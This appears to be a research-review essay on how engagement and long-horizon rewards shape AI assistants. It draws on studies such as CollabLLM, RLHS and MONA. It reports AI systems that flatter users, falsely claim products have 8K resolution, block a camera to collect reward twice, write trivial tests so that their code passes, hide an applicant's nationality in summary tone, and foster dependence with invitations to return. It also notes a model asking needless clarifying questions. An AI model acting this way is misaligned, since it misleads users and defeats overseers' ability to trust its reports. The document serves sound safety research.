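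Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much active users used them. The remaining version showed the danger of optimizing too far for the reward. Meta's reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but active users used it 2.9% less. The engineers then tried to keep that rate below 65%. This limit guards against a gap between predicted and actual engagement, but it can't show whether engagement benefits users. A seven-day test is also too short to catch a habit that takes months to form.

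### Trials that measured people

OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long randomized trial with 981 people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) explains that the trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), includes preregistered questions about how text compared with neutral and engaging voices, and how personal conversations compared with other kinds.

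Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice made no difference, but that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is worrying for a company that treats heavy use as a success. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round.

An experiment on sycophancy provides stronger evidence that the wish to return can separate from other effects on a person. In the live-chat study in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophancy had these estimated effects, in points on the study's rating scales:

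| Outcome | Effect of sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Belief that one is in the right | +1.06 |
| Willingness to repair the situation | −0.51 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.38 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +0.30 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.51 |

Sycophantic responses made people more certain they were in the right and less willing to make amends, yet people rated the sycophantic AI more highly and were more inclined to use it again. Some of them may have been in the right, but that can't explain the difference, because the chatbot's manner caused it. A company that trained on these ratings, or on stated intentions to return, would reward sycophancy. The study recorded people's intentions after a conversation, so it doesn't show whether they kept coming back for months.

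### What companies say they optimize

Developers still present retention as a sign of success. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven-day retention for Alibaba's sports assistant rose to 2.39 times its earlier level after an upgrade. The researchers don't publish the underlying rates, so retention could have risen from 5% to 12% or from 20% to 48%. They also compared July, in the offseason, with October, in the regular season, when new games give fans a reason to return each week. Questions about player transactions fell from 32% of the total to 4%. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the increase in retention solely to the upgrade. The assistant did become faster and more accurate, so some of the extra visits may well reflect a better service.

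OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company also looks at return visits, which it takes as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. According to employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

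A company could truthfully say that it doesn't optimize for time spent and still select models for return visits, including visits driven by dependence. On Chai, choosing replies that users wouldn't reject raised retention by about a quarter but lengthened conversations by less than 4%.

Outsiders can test a released assistant for sycophancy, although the 2024 simulations suggest that ordinary tests may miss behaviour aimed at a small group. Outsiders usually can't see which reactions a company rewards, how heavily it weights each one or which result it uses to choose between two versions. Meta has published part of this information for its social chatbots. OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in April 2025 and that its user tests include "usage patterns". The more specific claim that daily return visits favoured the sycophantic version comes from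 the four employees' accounts.

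## Should AI assistants be trained over longer horizons?

After OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. But "long-horizon" training often means something else, such as teaching a model to work for hours on a piece of software. These two kinds of training give a system different incentives to influence people.

### Long tasks and long relationships

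The task horizon is how much work a system does before someone or something judges the result. The relationship horizon is the period over which a user's reactions count towards the reward. A coding agent that works for six hours before automatic tests score the result has a long task horizon and no relationship horizon. A companion chatbot that exchanges a few lines with a user each evening and is rewarded for how the user feels after three months has a short task horizon and a long relationship horizon.

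Training over longer tasks has clear benefits. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains mainly to agents getting better at carrying out long sequences of steps and recovering from errors. The advantage can shrink or reverse when agents have fewer turns.

Suppose the coding agent is building a booking site, and the tests check that pages load within three seconds. The agent has no reason to persuade the site's owner that slow pages are normal, because her opinion doesn't affect the tests. It might still cheat by tampering with the tests.

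That changes if the owner rates the finished site. Suppose its pages take eight seconds to load and she would rate it 4 out of 10. If the agent had told her in the second hour that twelve seconds is typical for such sites, she might rate it 7. An objective covering all six hours rewards that remark, so a long task horizon now creates an incentive to influence the user.

A person can also be part of the task. A tutoring system rewarded for exam results can increase its reward by changing what a student knows and how hard she works, even if her opinion of the tutor doesn't count. Tutoring is meant to have that influence, but the system might also increase its reward by frightening her into studying all night.

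When an assistant is rewarded based on a user's reactions over weeks of conversation, her mood, beliefs and habits always affect the reward. The incentive to influence her therefore comes mainly from training on long relationships. A developer can train an assistant on long tasks without creating this incentive, as long as no one the assistant can influence judges the result.

### Judging a reply by the conversation that follows

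Scoring each reply separately rewards answers that please users immediately. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use assistants in practice, warns that optimizing for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term control over their own lives. It suggests training on long-term outcomes instead.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, took a small step in that direction. Before their method scores a reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The method samples several continuations and scores each conversation as a whole:

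$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{length},\, 1) + \text{judge's score}$$

Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets its weight. The judge is another language model, which rates qualities such as how engaging the conversation is. The reward for the reply is the average of *R* over the continuations.

In one test, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave finished code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another first asked what the user wanted. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the code higher, but the reward calculated over the next two or three turns was higher for the questions, because they led to a program that worked.

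Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Meta model this way. Its task performance was 18.5% better on average than the best comparison model's. This gain is relative and starts from a low base. Accuracy in mathematics, for example, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. When 201 crowd workers wrote documents with different assistants, the new training raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

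The model also asked some needless questions. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

These results support a longer horizon within a conversation, but not a horizon of months. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between performance and the amount of computation. The simulated users had fixed goals, such as producing a particular article, and the method measured success against a reference answer, so a model that persuaded its user to want a different article would have scored worse.

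Fixed goals are less suitable when a person's wishes ought to change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained in long simulated conversations to satisfy the preferences that a user, Charlie, had at the start. If Charlie initially endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

### Feedback after the consequences

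Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and an assistant can raise its rating by making that guess too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead delays feedback until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. In this method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens next.

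They tested the method on chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and courses. The shopping chatbot could see a table of product features that the customer couldn't. A larger language model played the customers and gave the feedback for training. With immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Satisfaction rose during training while the advice became less useful.

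Usefulness had a fixed definition, under which buying nothing scored 0 and buying something that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 scored 0.8.

Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and a return counted as regret.

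| Outcome | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart when they finished talking to them, even though one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is strong evidence that delayed feedback can correct misleading advice, at least when the truth becomes known soon afterwards.

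The method works well here because the outcome is a fact about a television. The chatbot can lie about the resolution but can't change it, and the study assigned each participant a fixed requirement. If someone instead asks whether to forgive her father, her later judgement depends on what she has come to believe about him, perhaps after weeks of talking to the assistant. Hindsight would give her more information, but the assistant could still influence the standards she uses to judge her decision.

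### Planning through an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite approach and keep the optimization short. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a high but undeserved reward later. Their method is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, it trains the system to choose the action *a* that maximizes

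$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here *s* is the current situation, *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, and *r*<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can then learn a long plan if the overseer recognizes each step as sensible, but it gains nothing from setting up a reward that the overseer didn't foresee.

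In one test, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push a single box into a hole. It earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera first, then push in two boxes and collect the reward twice.

If the honest route takes 10 steps and the dishonest one 25, the total rewards are 0.90 and 1.75, so an agent that plans ahead will block the camera. A purely myopic agent won't, because blocking the camera carries a 0.01 penalty and brings no immediate reward. But it has no reason to walk towards the box either, so the overseer has to reward the useful steps.

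In a version with a neural network, ordinary training led the agent to cheat in 91.5% of episodes. With a perfect overseer, the MONA agent never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time, according to released data that Heath (2026) checked in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon on the grid. Longer horizons made cheating more likely, but when the overseer's estimates were noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating.

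The other two experiments used language models and had two steps each. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which was scored on those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its scores rose while its programs did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. The model trained with MONA got lower scores in training but wrote better programs.

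In the other test, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used its own summary to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't do this and scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

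### What the overseer can't fix

Training with MONA rules out any good strategy that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They developed MONA for systems much more capable than today's. They don't recommend it for current systems, because people can still detect and correct most reward hacking in them.

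The method also depends on how the overseer forms its estimates. When the researchers replaced the overseer in the loan test with a simulation of the decision that would follow each summary, the model again learned to hide nationality. The training was still myopic, but approval now depended on outcomes.

Heath tried overseers that learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This was a small pilot by one researcher, with 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned to push a box is unlikely to have learned to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned overseers are safe.

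MONA's main limitation for assistants is that a single flattering reply can earn approval immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent this sycophancy, and Liang and colleagues set out to fix it with hindsight feedback. Farquhar and colleagues object that such feedback could reward multi-step hacking, as simulated outcomes did in the loan test, and would rather improve the overseer's judgement of single replies. Both concerns are reasonable. Hindsight feedback seems worth the risk for a chatbot that sells televisions, where false claims are the more pressing problem. The objection is stronger for an assistant that talks to someone every night for a year, because it can influence her later judgement.

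### Comfort after a bad decision

In a hypothetical example, Maya resigns after an argument with her manager. That night, she tells her AI assistant that she feels awful and asks for comfort. She can withdraw her resignation until Friday. A month earlier, she had written that she wanted to stay until she found a better job.

The assistant could reassure Maya that she was right to leave. It could sympathize and then remind her about Friday. Or it could sympathize without mentioning Friday and invite her to talk about it every evening. The table shows invented scores for these three approaches. The outside judge reads the conversations, knows what Maya wrote beforehand and has never used the assistant.

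| Approach | Rating that night | Rating a month later | Visits that month | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure her | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Mention Friday | 7 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Invite nightly talks | 8 | 9 | 26 | 2 |

Training on immediate ratings would favour reassuring Maya. If the assistant could only reassure her or mention Friday, waiting a month to judge its reply would correct this, because by then she would be struggling to pay the rent if it had reassured her, or back at work if it had mentioned Friday.

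But nightly talks get the highest rating after a month. Although Maya is just as short of money, after 26 sympathetic conversations she sees her resignation as the moment she stood up for herself, and her rating is sincere. Scoring by return visits favours the nightly talks by an even wider margin and penalises mentioning Friday, because Maya has less to talk about once she has her job back.

Only the outside judge prefers the reply that mentions Friday, and the judge could be wrong. Perhaps the job was making Maya ill, and leaving was the best thing she could have done. Holding her to what she wrote a month earlier would then keep her from learning from experience. The judge also has to read very private conversations, which many people would refuse to allow.

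If the judge approved each reply separately, as in MONA, the assistant would not be rewarded for making Maya dependent so that she rates it highly later. But each invitation to talk again tomorrow can look kind on its own, so the judge also needs to see the earlier conversations. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about ordinary content checks, which may approve many individual replies but miss repeated endorsement. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) partly solves this with a test for "engagement hooks" such as unfinished topics, making the user feel guilty for being away, and uncalled-for invitations to return.

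### Measuring what months of conversation do

Researchers have begun to study effects that build up over repeated conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that followed users over time and found the effect described in the title. Ratings of the assistant would not capture this harm, and the company might even benefit from it, since someone who finds her friends tiring may talk to the assistant more.

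Studies of assistants with memory often address different questions. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) compared agents with and without memory over 20 sessions by task success, user effort and conversation length. In a study with real users, memory's advantage in user satisfaction grew over the sessions. These measures can show that an agent remembers someone's preferences, but not whether it helped create them. Neither study appears to have compared assistants trained over different relationship horizons.

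*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to track changes in users over months. In the paper's example, ten mentions of depressive thoughts in one conversation might reflect curiosity, but ten mentions spread across ten weekly conversations could be a sign of serious trouble. Controlled trials typically last only weeks. Simulated users become less realistic over longer periods, so a method that relies on simulation, like that of Liang and colleagues, would be hard to extend to a year.

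Mitchell and colleagues also propose using such measurements as training rewards. These rewards would have the same weakness as surveys of feed users. An assistant could improve someone's answers to a loneliness questionnaire by persuading her that she doesn't need friends.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that companies that earn money from retention have a conflict of interest. It proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design training and evaluation, and having independent reviewers check whether both serve users. Separate teams would also need the power to stop a release, since OpenAI reportedly released the GPT-4o update despite concerns from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone.
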